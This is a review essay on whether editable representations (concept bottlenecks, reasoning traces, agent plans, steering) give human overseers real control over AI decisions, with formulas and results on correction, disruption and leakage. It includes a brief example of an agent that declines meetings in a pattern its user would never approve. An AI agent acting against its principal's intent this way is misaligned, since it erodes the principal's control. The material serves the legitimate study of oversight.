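# Do editable intermediate representations give human overseers real control over model decisions?

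## What can be edited, and what would count as control

An editable intermediate representation is a human-readable state between an AI system's input and its decision. A person can change this state, and the system then recomputes its decision. The representation may be a list of detected features, a written chain of reasoning, a plan, or an internal signal with a readable label. Researchers build such representations partly to explain decisions and partly to let an *overseer*, the person responsible for noticing and correcting a system's errors, fix a single decision without retraining the model.

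*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the simplest case with a bird classifier. The model first checks a photograph for a short list of visible features, then uses that list to predict the species. In the example, it misses the stripes on the bird's chest and predicts the wrong species. The user compares the list with the photograph and switches "striped chest" on, and the model then predicts the species correctly. Whether this edit amounts to control over the model is harder to say than the example suggests, because the stripes are obvious and there is only one bird to check.

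### Concept bottleneck models

The classifier in the example is a *concept bottleneck model*, an older idea that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived for modern neural networks. A *concept* is a named, human-understandable feature that the model scores before it decides. The model has two parts. A concept encoder g turns the input x into a vector of concept scores ĉ, and a task predictor f turns those scores into the decision ŷ:

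ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

A *test-time edit*, which most papers call an intervention, replaces one or more entries of ĉ with values that a person supplies. This gives an edited vector c′ and a new decision:

ŷ′ = f(c′)

The concept scores form a bottleneck because f receives no other input. Koh and colleagues point out that if a second path ran from the input straight to the decision, nobody could cleanly edit a single concept, since that path might carry information about the same concept. A model that predicts the concepts and the label side by side is even worse for editing. Its concepts are readable, but changing them does not affect the label.

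The bird model that Bogani and colleagues built to tell two sparrow species apart uses six concepts, and its f is a logistic regression. The log-odds of one species equal a constant plus the sum of each concept's value times its weight, so switching concept j from 0 to 1 adds its weight w_j to the log-odds. The label flips only if w_j is larger than the margin by which the wrong species was ahead. A user can therefore make a correct edit and see no change in the label, even in a design this transparent.

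Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train the two parts. An *independent* bottleneck learns f from the true concept labels, and a *sequential* one learns f from the scores that g produces. A *joint* bottleneck learns both at once by minimising, over the training examples,

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

where L_Y penalises wrong decisions, L_C penalises wrong concept scores, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose concept layer has human names attached and little else. The choice of training bears on editing, because a person who corrects a concept hands f a true value, and a predictor that learned only from g's scores may have met few inputs like it.

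An edit changes the model's value for a concept but nothing outside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve its grading of the disease. They expected test-time edits to help most where people can identify a concept, such as a bird's wing colour, more easily than the final answer, such as its exact species. Their tests used *oracle edits*, in which the experimenter replaces predicted concepts with true labels and no user takes part. Accuracy rose substantially with these edits.

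### Written reasoning, plans and internal activations

With language models, users can instead edit the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents *Hippo*, a prototype that shows this reasoning as a tree of short passages. Users can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate a passage, and the model then answers from the edited tree. *Vis-CoT* (2025) describes a similar graph in which users remove wrong steps and add new premises. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users revise the text directly, as in a document with tracked changes. The software highlights the edited passage, removes most of what followed it, and sends the result back to the model with the original question. Without these steps, a model that sees a lightly corrected version of its old reasoning may write the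 same wrong continuation again. Because the model still sees the question, its new answer has the form f(x, c′), whereas a concept bottleneck's answer has the form f(c′). The question can therefore affect the answer without going through the edited reasoning, which is the side path that Koh and colleagues warned about.

For agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser, the editable representation is the plan. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, users could add, rewrite or split the steps of an agent's plan before it ran. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose user edits the plan on screen and then presses "Accept Plan" to start the work. The prototype in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) also lets users give feedback on one part of a plan and edit its overall structure. Users can fix a flawed plan before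 the agent acts, but editing the plan cannot correct a mistake that first arises when the agent carries out a sound step badly.

The last editable form is the network's internal activations. *Steering* means changing a language model's activations during generation to push its output towards or away from a concept. A common method is to find a direction v that corresponds to the concept and add it to the model's hidden state h with strength α, so that h′ = h + αv. The effect varies with concept and strength, so much that *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict success from the first few steps of generation. Developers can also build labelled concepts into the model from the start. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a layer that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. According to *Steerling-8B* (2026),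 Guide Labs' release announcement for the resulting model, users can suppress or amplify a named concept without retraining. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) explains that the model computes an activation for each of 33,732 labelled concepts, and the user replaces an activation with a target value. This is formally the same edit as switching on "striped chest", but a person cannot read through 33,732 entries as they could six, so someone or something has to pick out the entry worth checking.

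### What control requires

An edit that changes the output shows that the person has causal influence, but most accounts of human control require more. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define "meaningful human control" precisely, taking the phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and able to affect part of a process while lacking the information or the options that matter. They cite the operator whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on.

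Their theory sets two necessary conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would have been different had those facts or reasons been different. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this test even if it scores well, because it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. The *tracing* condition requires that someone can trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates this condition as requiring that this person understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. An edit control supports tracking only narrowly, because it lets a person enforce the right response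 by hand in one case, and only if that person is looking. A well-designed system might track its designers' reasons without any edits, so meaningful human control is broader than control by editing.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more usable test for human overseers. They see the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. The first is causal power, which means the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and they call it a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the decision situation, including that something is going wrong and which action would help. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on any available course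 of action and follow it through. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose self-control without any fault of character if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, since a racist who oversees university admissions could use a working override to make the outcomes worse. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

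In the bird example, the switch gives the person causal power, and the list of concepts helps somewhat with epistemic access. The other two conditions must come from the person and from how the job is organised.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn the conditions into a process of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds when the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention then requires an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks in the circumstances. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, editable representations should be judged by what happens to the wrong decisions rather than by what the interface allows. They also warn against arrangements that make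 people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

*Nominal control* is a formal power to change decisions that in practice seldom changes the wrong ones. Pseudo-options can make control nominal, but it can also be nominal when all the options work. In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that, in fast systems, putting a human in the loop guarantees little if that person must supervise actions at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

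### An accounting of corrected errors

To tell real control from nominal control, one can follow the wrong decisions and count how many come out right because of an edit. Several things have to happen in sequence, and each can fail:

share of errors corrected = r × n × e × p × t

| Factor | What it measures | Nearest condition for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| r, review | The share of wrong decisions that come before a person at all | Available information |
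| n, noticing | The share of reviewed errors that the person recognises as errors | Detection, self-control |
| e, editing | The share of noticed errors for which the person makes the correct edit | Interpretation, fitting intentions |
| p, propagation | The share of correct edits that make the decision right | Causal power |
| t, timing | The share of those successful edits that come before the decision takes effect | Feasibility |

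The product is exact because each factor counts only the cases that passed the one before. For the same reason, it is risky to fill in the factors from published results. An experiment with oracle edits may measure p over all the errors a model makes, while the formula requires p for only the errors that people notice and edit correctly. Those may well be the easy or conspicuous errors, and edits may not work equally well on them.

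Since no factor can exceed one, the product can never exceed its smallest factor. Editing gives no control over errors that nobody reviews or through concepts that the predictor ignores, however well the other steps work. Timing can also remove control even when every earlier step works. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer may have no causal power at all if an override is possible for only a split second.

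The formula leaves out decisions that an edit corrects by luck. With only two possible labels, any edit that flips a wrong label makes it right, even if the model had scored the edited concept correctly. A measured *correction rate*, the share of wrong decisions that edits make right, can therefore be somewhat higher than the product.

Edits also do damage. The participants of Bogani and colleagues sometimes changed concepts that the model had detected correctly, and Gaube and colleagues count the risks that human intervention introduces among those that good oversight should reduce. The *disruption rate* d is the share of right decisions that edits make wrong. If the model alone is right in a share a of cases, and k is the correction rate, then accuracy after editing is

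a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)k

so editing improves accuracy only when (1 − a)k is larger than a × d. The better the model, the more right decisions there are to spoil and the fewer wrong ones to repair, and the lower the disruption rate has to be for editing to pay. A reviewer who catches many errors can still leave an accurate system worse than before. The formula also counts all mistakes alike. Where one missed error costs far more than many spoiled routine decisions, each case needs a weight for its severity.

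This accounting works badly when decisions can't be marked right or wrong one at a time. Baum and colleagues describe such a case, in which an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, a pattern she would never have approved. Someone who reviewed the refusals singly would find nothing to edit, and reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Baum and colleagues therefore want the overseer to set the agent's purposes, limits and priorities before it starts, to step in during the work when conditions fixed in advance call for it, and to inspect the pattern of its actions afterwards.

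## What simulated corrections achieve

Most experiments on test-time edits use oracle edits instead of a human editor. They therefore mainly test propagation, the factor p in the accounting above, and assume the other steps succeed.

### The standard experiment

Koh and colleagues set the pattern that later papers follow. It needs a test set in which every example comes with its true label and a true value for each concept. The experiment then runs as follows:

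1. Train the model, then freeze it so that none of its weights change.
2. Run it on a test example to get its concept scores and its decision.
3. Replace one concept, or one group of related concepts, with the true values, and keep the model's own scores for the rest.
4. Recompute the decision from this mixed list.
5. Replace the next concept or group and recompute, until no predicted values are left.

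Repeating this over the whole test set gives a curve of error against the number of edits.

Koh and colleagues first did this with knee X-rays, which their model grades for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Before any edits, the root mean square error (roughly, the typical distance from the radiologists' grade) was a little over 0.4. Supplying the true values of two features lowered it to about 0.3. The researchers edited the features in the same order for every X-ray, because they had ranked them in advance by how much each one helped on separate data.

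The second test used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. Many of these concepts fall into groups that describe a single property, so the oracle supplied the correct values for a whole group at once, as a person would by naming the wing colour. Accuracy again rose substantially, but only after edits to several groups. The program picked the groups at random, and many of them were probably irrelevant to identifying the bird.

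Models trained in the three ways responded differently to edits. Without edits, the joint bird model had the lowest error, 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. But the independent model, whose predictor was trained on true concept values, responded best to edits on both tasks. A developer may therefore have to accept lower accuracy on unedited cases to get higher accuracy on edited ones, which makes little sense if edits are rare.

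One knee model, which Koh and colleagues call the "control" model, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. They had trained it jointly with a very small λ (0.01), and its concept scores no longer matched their names well. Knee models with a linear predictor also gained less from edits than models with a small neural network in its place, although the two kinds were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. Accuracy on concepts and decisions is evidently not enough to tell whether a model will respond well to edits, so developers have to test the edits directly.

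### Choosing which concept to edit

Nobody will check 112 concepts for every bird, so the order of the edits matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for picking the next concept. One simple rule starts with the most uncertain concept, which for a yes-or-no concept means the one with a score closest to 0.5. Another looks for the largest expected effect on the decision. For a concept i with score ĉ_i, it computes

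s_i = (1 − ĉ_i) D(ŷ_{i=0}, ŷ) + ĉ_i D(ŷ_{i=1}, ŷ)

Here ŷ is the model's current set of label probabilities, ŷ_{i=0} and ŷ_{i=1} are the probabilities after setting concept i to 0 or 1, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A concept ranks high if a change in its value is plausible according to the model's own score and would change the label probabilities a lot.

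On the bird photographs, halving the error took 43 edits per image in random order and 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. When edits were made to whole groups of concepts, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the most uncertain first. On a set of skin images, the expected-effect rule did best, though its lead over random order was smaller. A rule that began with the model's largest concept errors did exceptionally well everywhere, but no real editor could use it because finding those errors requires the true values.

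The usable rules depend on the model's own scores, so they can miss confident errors. If a model is confident that a striped chest is plain, the uncertainty rule puts that concept near the bottom of the list. Shin and colleagues found a similar problem in artificial data with very noisy inputs, where uncertainty apparently stopped tracking error and the rule fell behind others.

They also calculated the total time for one image as the time to run the model, plus any extra runs that the selection rule needs, plus the number of edits times the time for each. For the bird images, people had taken about 0.7 seconds on average to label one concept. One pass through the concept encoder took 0.019 seconds, and the predictor was faster still. Human time therefore makes up most of the total, so a rule that uses more computing to save a few edits is nearly always worth it. At 0.7 seconds each, 12 edits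 take about 8 seconds and 43 take about 30. Sharing a fixed number of edits across a batch, so that hard images got more than easy ones, also helped.

Changing the order of edits does not help a model that responds badly to them. On the skin images, edits raised the error of the sequential and joint models whichever rule was used to choose the concepts. Shin and colleagues suspect the cause is *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information about the decision that is not part of the concept's meaning.

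Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* with emergency rooms in mind, where a practitioner has time for only a few checks and may lack full expertise. It approximates the predictor with a few shallow decision trees and uses these to recommend small combinations of concepts to check. They tested it on news items and restaurant reviews that a model had gotten wrong, with three doctoral students supplying the concept labels. In one review, a diner praised everything except the loud music and gave four stars, but the model predicted five. The method recommended checking "customer expectations", which the review never mentions, and lowering that concept corrected the rating. Overall, the method corrected errors in fewer steps than the other rankings, one of which did worse than random order, but some errors remained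 after every edit it recommended.

### Making one edit go further

In a standard concept bottleneck model, editing one concept leaves the others unchanged, even though confirming that a bird has white wings is also evidence that its belly is white. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that uses this evidence. After each edit, the network predicts all the concepts again from the partly corrected list, and its predictions replace every value except those the person supplied. It learns from simulated editing sessions on the ordinary training data, so it needs no extra labels.

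Without realignment, which updates related concepts after each edit, the baseline model needed about 13 edits per image to go from 68% to 90% accuracy on CUB. Realignment cut the number of edits needed for a given accuracy by more than 70% in some cases. Tests with oracle edits, which are always correct, cannot reveal the risk that realignment would spread a mistaken edit to related concepts. Even a correct edit could spoil concepts that the model had right. If a bird has white wings and a dark belly, for example, correcting the wing color could lead realignment to change the belly to white.

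Realignment uses an edit to one concept to update the other concepts in the same case. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) store edits in a memory for later use, because the usual set-up discards each edit after applying it once.

### Editing networks that have no concept layer

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the experiment to ordinary neural networks. They first define *intervenability*, the average drop in loss that edits bring about:

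E[ L_Y(f(ĉ), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y) ]

The average is over test cases and edited lists c′, which the experimenter draws according to some editing rule. A larger value means more effective edits. However, corrections and disruptions offset each other in the average, so it does not show how often either occurs. It can also be positive when no decision changes, because the loss falls whenever the model becomes more confident in a right answer.

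To edit an ordinary network, they begin by training a *probe*, a small model q that predicts the concepts from the network's internal activations z. This takes only a small set of examples with concept labels. When a user supplies concept values c′, the software searches for new activations z′ that stay close to the old ones but from which the probe reads the user's values. It does so by minimising

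d(z, z′) + μ L_C(q(z′), c′)

where d is a distance and μ sets how strictly the probe's reading must match the edit. The rest of the network then computes its decision from z′. Nothing in ordinary training makes the network respond sensibly to such altered activations, so Laguna and colleagues also fine-tune it to make good decisions after edits.

On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks were more intervenable than concept bottleneck models. But the models had to decide whether the X-ray showed any finding at all, and the concepts were the other labels taken from the same radiologists' reports. Most of those labels were specific findings, so a full set of true concepts nearly determines the answer.

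### Correction and disruption rates in newer models

Average accuracy doesn't show how many right decisions the edits spoil. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report both the wrong decisions that edits fix and the right ones they spoil. Their model scores an image on a long list of concepts (4,751 for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories) and scores the name of each category on the same list. It then picks the category whose scores best match the image's. The main edit adds a fixed amount, set as a multiple of a typical high score δ, to the score of every concept labelled as present in the image. They also tried replacing all of the image's scores with the yes-or-no labels.

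| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | Correction rate | Disruption rate | CUB accuracy | Correction rate | Disruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – | 76.46% | – | – |
| Add 0.5δ | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Add δ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Add 2δ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
| Replace the whole list | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |

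The headline result comes from the mildest edit. On ImageNet, doubling the edit's strength corrected ten more errors in every hundred but lowered accuracy, because it also made some right answers wrong. The model starts with about 4.5 right answers for every wrong one, so making 1% of the right answers wrong cancels out correcting about 4.5% of the errors.

Full replacement is the closest to the standard oracle edit, and it failed badly. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which miss many concepts that are present and don't record how strongly each one shows. A person ticking boxes on a screen also gives yes-or-no answers, but would probably change a few entries rather than all 4,751.

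### When the correction contains the answer

The labels in this experiment also depend on the right answer. They come from an object detector, which Shi and colleagues prompted only with concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true category. Every concept marked as present is therefore on that category's list, and raising its score pushes the model towards the right answer. In a separate check, they deleted all the concepts outside the true category's list. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, which is most of the gain from the headline edit, even though they had not corrected any concepts.

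In a control that shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy fell to 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB. The benefit therefore depends on which concepts the edit raises. But shuffling also removes the hint about the category, so the control cannot separate the two explanations.

The circularity is plainer in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), where the editable representation is text. One model writes several captions for an image, software removes any category names, and a second model classifies the image from the captions alone. To test editing, Cagliyan and colleagues took images from the 20 categories that the classifier most often got wrong and added one phrase to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points on three datasets, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB.

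The added phrase was the top-ranked concept of the image's true category. Cagliyan and colleagues had ranked phrases by how far a category's score drops when the phrase is removed from the captions, so they were adding the words that most strongly signal the right answer. Choosing those words requires knowing the category, and a user who knew it could enter it directly instead of editing the caption. The test also doesn't check whether the phrase is true of the image. It shows that the classifier responds to edited text, but a phrase from the wrong category might change its prediction just as easily, and they report no disruption rate. Both papers describe these tests as human intervention, but in the measured tests no person looked at an image and decided what to change.

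In the original bird experiment, Koh and colleagues dealt with noisy individual labels in CUB by taking a majority vote and giving every bird of a species the same concept values. An oracle that corrects all the concepts therefore gives the predictor a description of the species, and Shin and colleagues found that the error falls to zero. When they instead used the labels people had given to each photograph, correcting concepts in random order, or the most uncertain first, did not reduce the error at all. Correcting the largest concept errors first did reduce it, but the error began to rise again after about ten edits. The individual labels came from single crowdworkers who were not bird experts, which may explain much of the difference, but a real user also has only one photograph and their own judgment to rely on.

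### An editor who is never wrong and never tired

Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic, partly because the simulated editor never misidentifies a concept. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such mistakes. They generated pictures of robots of two invented types, with a known rule linking body parts to type. A concept bottleneck model classified 84.5% of the robots correctly on its own and 92.0% after perfect edits to all the concepts it was uncertain about. They then simulated an expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept. Accuracy reached 88.6% when this expert edited at most one concept per robot, but only 86.0% when the expert edited all the uncertain concepts.

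More editing made things worse because a fallible editor also overwrites values that were correct. Replacing a concept's value improves it on average only if the editor is more accurate than the model on that concept. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model got about 3.4% of its concept values wrong. An editor with 80% accuracy who overwrote every value would raise that share to 20%. This is another reason to have people edit only the concepts where the model is weak, provided they are more accurate than the model there.

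Skirzyński and colleagues tested both a simulated expert and a language model as editors. Each answered about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the simulated expert recovered 42% of the gain from perfect edits, while the language model recovered only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, and there it did no better than chance. An editor who struggles with the same concepts as the model being corrected will add little, even if their average accuracy is high.

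Making models more responsive to edits doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that gain more from correct edits also lose more from incorrect ones.

The oracle also reviews every case without becoming less reliable. Halving the bird error takes 12 edits per photograph. For all 5,794 photographs in the CUB test set, that is about 69,500 correct answers, or 13.5 hours of work without a break.

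## Why a correct edit can leave the decision wrong

Some models make worse predictions even when every edit is correct. This happened with Koh and colleagues' "control" knee model and with two of the skin-image models that Shin and colleagues tested. Leakage is the usual suspected cause, but a correct edit can also do harm without it.

### What a concept's score can hide

Suppose a bird model scores "white wings" at about 0.62 for one species of gull and about 0.71 for another. Both scores mean that the wings are white. The gap between them has nothing to do with wing colour, but the task predictor has learned to use it to tell the two species apart. A user looks at a photograph of the first species, sees white wings and sets the score to 1. The edit is correct, but it removes the difference that the predictor relied on. Since 1 is closer to 0.71 than to 0.62, the predictor will probably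 switch from the first species, which was right, to the second.

Joint training encourages this because the concept encoder can reduce the loss on decisions by encoding hints about the species in its scores. Doing so barely lowers concept accuracy, since 0.62 and 0.71 both round to "present". An independent bottleneck's predictor is trained on data without these small differences, which probably helps explain why Koh and colleagues found this type of bottleneck the most responsive to edits.

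Researchers define leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells us about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms. In task leakage, the model's value for a concept tells more about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

In interconcept leakage, it tells more about some other concept than the true value does:

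I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a score for each form of leakage. They found both forms in *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Mutual information is hard to estimate for such vectors. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data in which the experimenter sets how much the label depends on information outside the concepts.

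Leakage grows when the concept list lacks something the predictor needs. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured leakage on the CUB bird photographs with the Oracle Impurity Score, an older index that is higher when individual concepts carry more information that doesn't belong to them. A jointly trained model scored 4.7 with the full concept list and 16.3 after they removed the most predictive half of the concepts.

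### Hard and soft values

The obvious remedy is to give the predictor only yes-or-no values, called *hard* concepts, instead of the scores, called *soft* concepts. With hard concepts, both gulls in the example would have the value 1 for white wings, so a user who confirmed that their wings were white would change nothing.

Hard concepts make the model less accurate before any edits. In Galliamov and colleagues' bird tests, the jointly trained soft model identified 70.8% of the species correctly and the hard one 65.0%, although both got 95.6% of the concepts right. With independent training, the soft model had no advantage, scoring 63.9% to the hard model's 64.4%. The jointly trained soft model's extra accuracy therefore seems to come from leakage.

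They then corrected random groups of concepts and tracked accuracy. The joint soft model's accuracy had pronounced dips midway through the sequence of corrections. The hard models eventually reached high accuracy but improved slowly over the first few edits, especially on AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Slow early improvement is a serious drawback because a busy overseer may make only one or two edits per case.

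Hard values also do not remove all leakage. The jointly trained hard model had an impurity score of 4.3, not far below the soft model's 4.7, perhaps because an encoder can still influence which way an uncertain concept rounds.

Galliamov and colleagues propose keeping soft values but adding a training penalty on the information that the concepts carry about the input, I(X; C), while preserving what they carry about the label, I(C; Y). This more than halved the joint soft model's impurity score, to 2.0, and they report that accuracy then rose with every additional group edited. However, one penalised model averaged 65.6% over the whole sequence of edits on CUB, below its 72.7% accuracy without edits. That is impossible if accuracy only rises, so the two figures may come from different set-ups. The claim that the penalty reduces leakage is therefore better supported than the size of the gain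 per edit.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to eliminate leakage. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles from a concept list that omits "scales", however well it predicts the listed concepts. Real lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. A strict bottleneck then discards information about the missing concepts, even when it is visible in the image.

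Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) show in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* how much accuracy a model can lose when its concept list is incomplete. They cut the list for CUB from 112 concepts to 22 and the one for AwA2 from 85 to 9, then measured accuracy before any edits. They also trained a simple linear classifier on the true values of the remaining concepts. Its accuracy roughly indicates what a hard model could achieve if someone corrected every entry.

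| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck, no edits | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model (leaky), no edits | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Linear classifier given all the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On AwA2, correcting all nine concepts for every animal would still leave accuracy well below that of an unedited leaky model. On CUB, full correction beats the unedited leaky model by 20 points. The benefit of leakage therefore depends on what the concept list leaves out and how much editing people will do.

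Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to edits when the concept list is incomplete, but blames the way they are trained. The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[ L_Y(f(c, z), y) ]

Here c is the full list of true concepts and z is the *residual*, the extra information the model carries alongside them. The term penalises decisions that are still wrong when every concept has its true value, so the predictor has to learn to use those values. One test model had 22 concepts and a residual of 500 unlabelled numbers. With this term, it reached 73.3% accuracy on CUB before any edits, compared with 47.6% for a model with minimal leakage, and edits raised its accuracy further. It also gave weight to much the same concepts as the minimal-leakage model, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five strongest inputs for each species. Two minimal-leakage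 models trained from different random starts shared 4.5. Without the term, the test model shared only 2.0 with the minimal-leakage model.

Marcou and colleagues found the same dependence on training in a different design. When the model had a residual of 500 numbers and no such term, correcting more and more concepts barely changed its accuracy. Adding the term made the model respond strongly to corrections. A developer who adds a large residual to improve accuracy can disable the edit control without visibly changing the screen.

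Critics of leakage also complain that users cannot fully reconstruct how a leaky model reached its decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain a decision with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is a fair answer about explanation but a weaker one about control, because the residual has no named concepts for a person to edit. If the error lies there, the decision can stay wrong even after a person corrects all 22 concepts.

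The design of Marcou and colleagues goes some way towards meeting this problem, because an edit to a concept also updates the residual. The model learns how the two vary together. With one concept and one residual number, changing the concept's internal score from μ_c to z_c moves the expected residual by

(covariance of concept and residual ÷ variance of concept) × (z_c − μ_c)

If the covariance is close to zero, the residual barely changes, which is a stated limitation of the method. The updates can also worsen the model's concept scores overall, as the first few edits on AwA2 did slightly before later edits improved them. Singhi and colleagues' realignment method carries the same risk.

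### Correcting one of two errors

Even a model with no leakage and a complete list of concepts can make worse decisions when someone corrects only some of the concept values. For example, a predictor might compute 3a − 3b + 0.5 from two yes-or-no concepts, a and b, and answer "yes" when the result is positive. In this example, neither concept is present, but the model has wrongly detected both.

| State of the list | a | b | Score | Decision |
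|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own values | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes (right) |
| Only a corrected | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | No (wrong) |
| Only b corrected | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | Yes (right) |
| Both corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes (right) |

The model's original decision is correct only because its two errors cancel. If a user notices only the error in *a* and fixes it correctly, the decision becomes wrong. Such paired errors are plausible, since a single shadow across a bird could cause the encoder to get two concepts wrong.

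Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study this problem in general. Let R_S be the model's average loss after an oracle has corrected the set of concepts S, and let R_∅ be its loss before any edits. The harm of correcting S is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

and the correction is harmful if this is above zero. *Endpoint harm* is the value when S contains every listed concept, and *partial harm* is the value for any smaller set. Partial harm matters more in practice, since few people will check a list of hundreds.

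The first result from Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, concerns the defence of leakage, which calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the residual to contain all the information the input gives about the label beyond what the true concepts give. *Localisation* requires an edit to overwrite the part of the representation that holds a concept's information about the label. They prove that a correct edit can do unlimited harm even when a model satisfies localisation exactly and comes arbitrarily close to satisfying sufficiency.

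A small version of their construction shows how. Suppose the model must predict Y = C + 10U, where C is a listed concept, U is a relevant fact missing from the list, and both are 0 or 1. The residual z stores U indirectly. It is 1 if U differs from the model's own value for C, and 0 if they match. The predictor recovers U by comparing z with whatever value of C it receives.

1. Suppose C and U are both 1, so the right answer is 11, but the model wrongly predicts 0 for C.
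2. U differs from that 0, so z is 1. The predictor correctly recovers U = 1 and outputs 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by 1.
3. A person corrects C to 1. The residual z is still 1, so the predictor now concludes that U must differ from 1 and takes it to be 0.
4. It outputs 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by 10.

Replacing the 10 with a larger number makes the damage as large as one wants. But the answer was already wrong before the edit, so the edit makes an existing error larger rather than adding a new one. If it only matters whether the decision is right, the edit neither helps nor harms. The proof also does not show how often trained networks scramble information in this way.

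Verghese and colleagues used artificial data with only five listed concepts, so they could test all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders in which to make them. With ordinary training, 84% of the orders were harmful. Harm was more common when the label depended more heavily on concepts missing from the list.

In an experiment on CUB, models with a residual were trained on each of 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and the concepts were corrected in 512 random orders. Adding L_int to the training reduced average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so full correction now helped on average. Yet 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one state in which the average loss was higher than before any edits. L_int covers only the fully corrected list, so it doesn't directly reduce the loss in partly corrected states.

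Their remedy is a second training term, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss:

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S) ]

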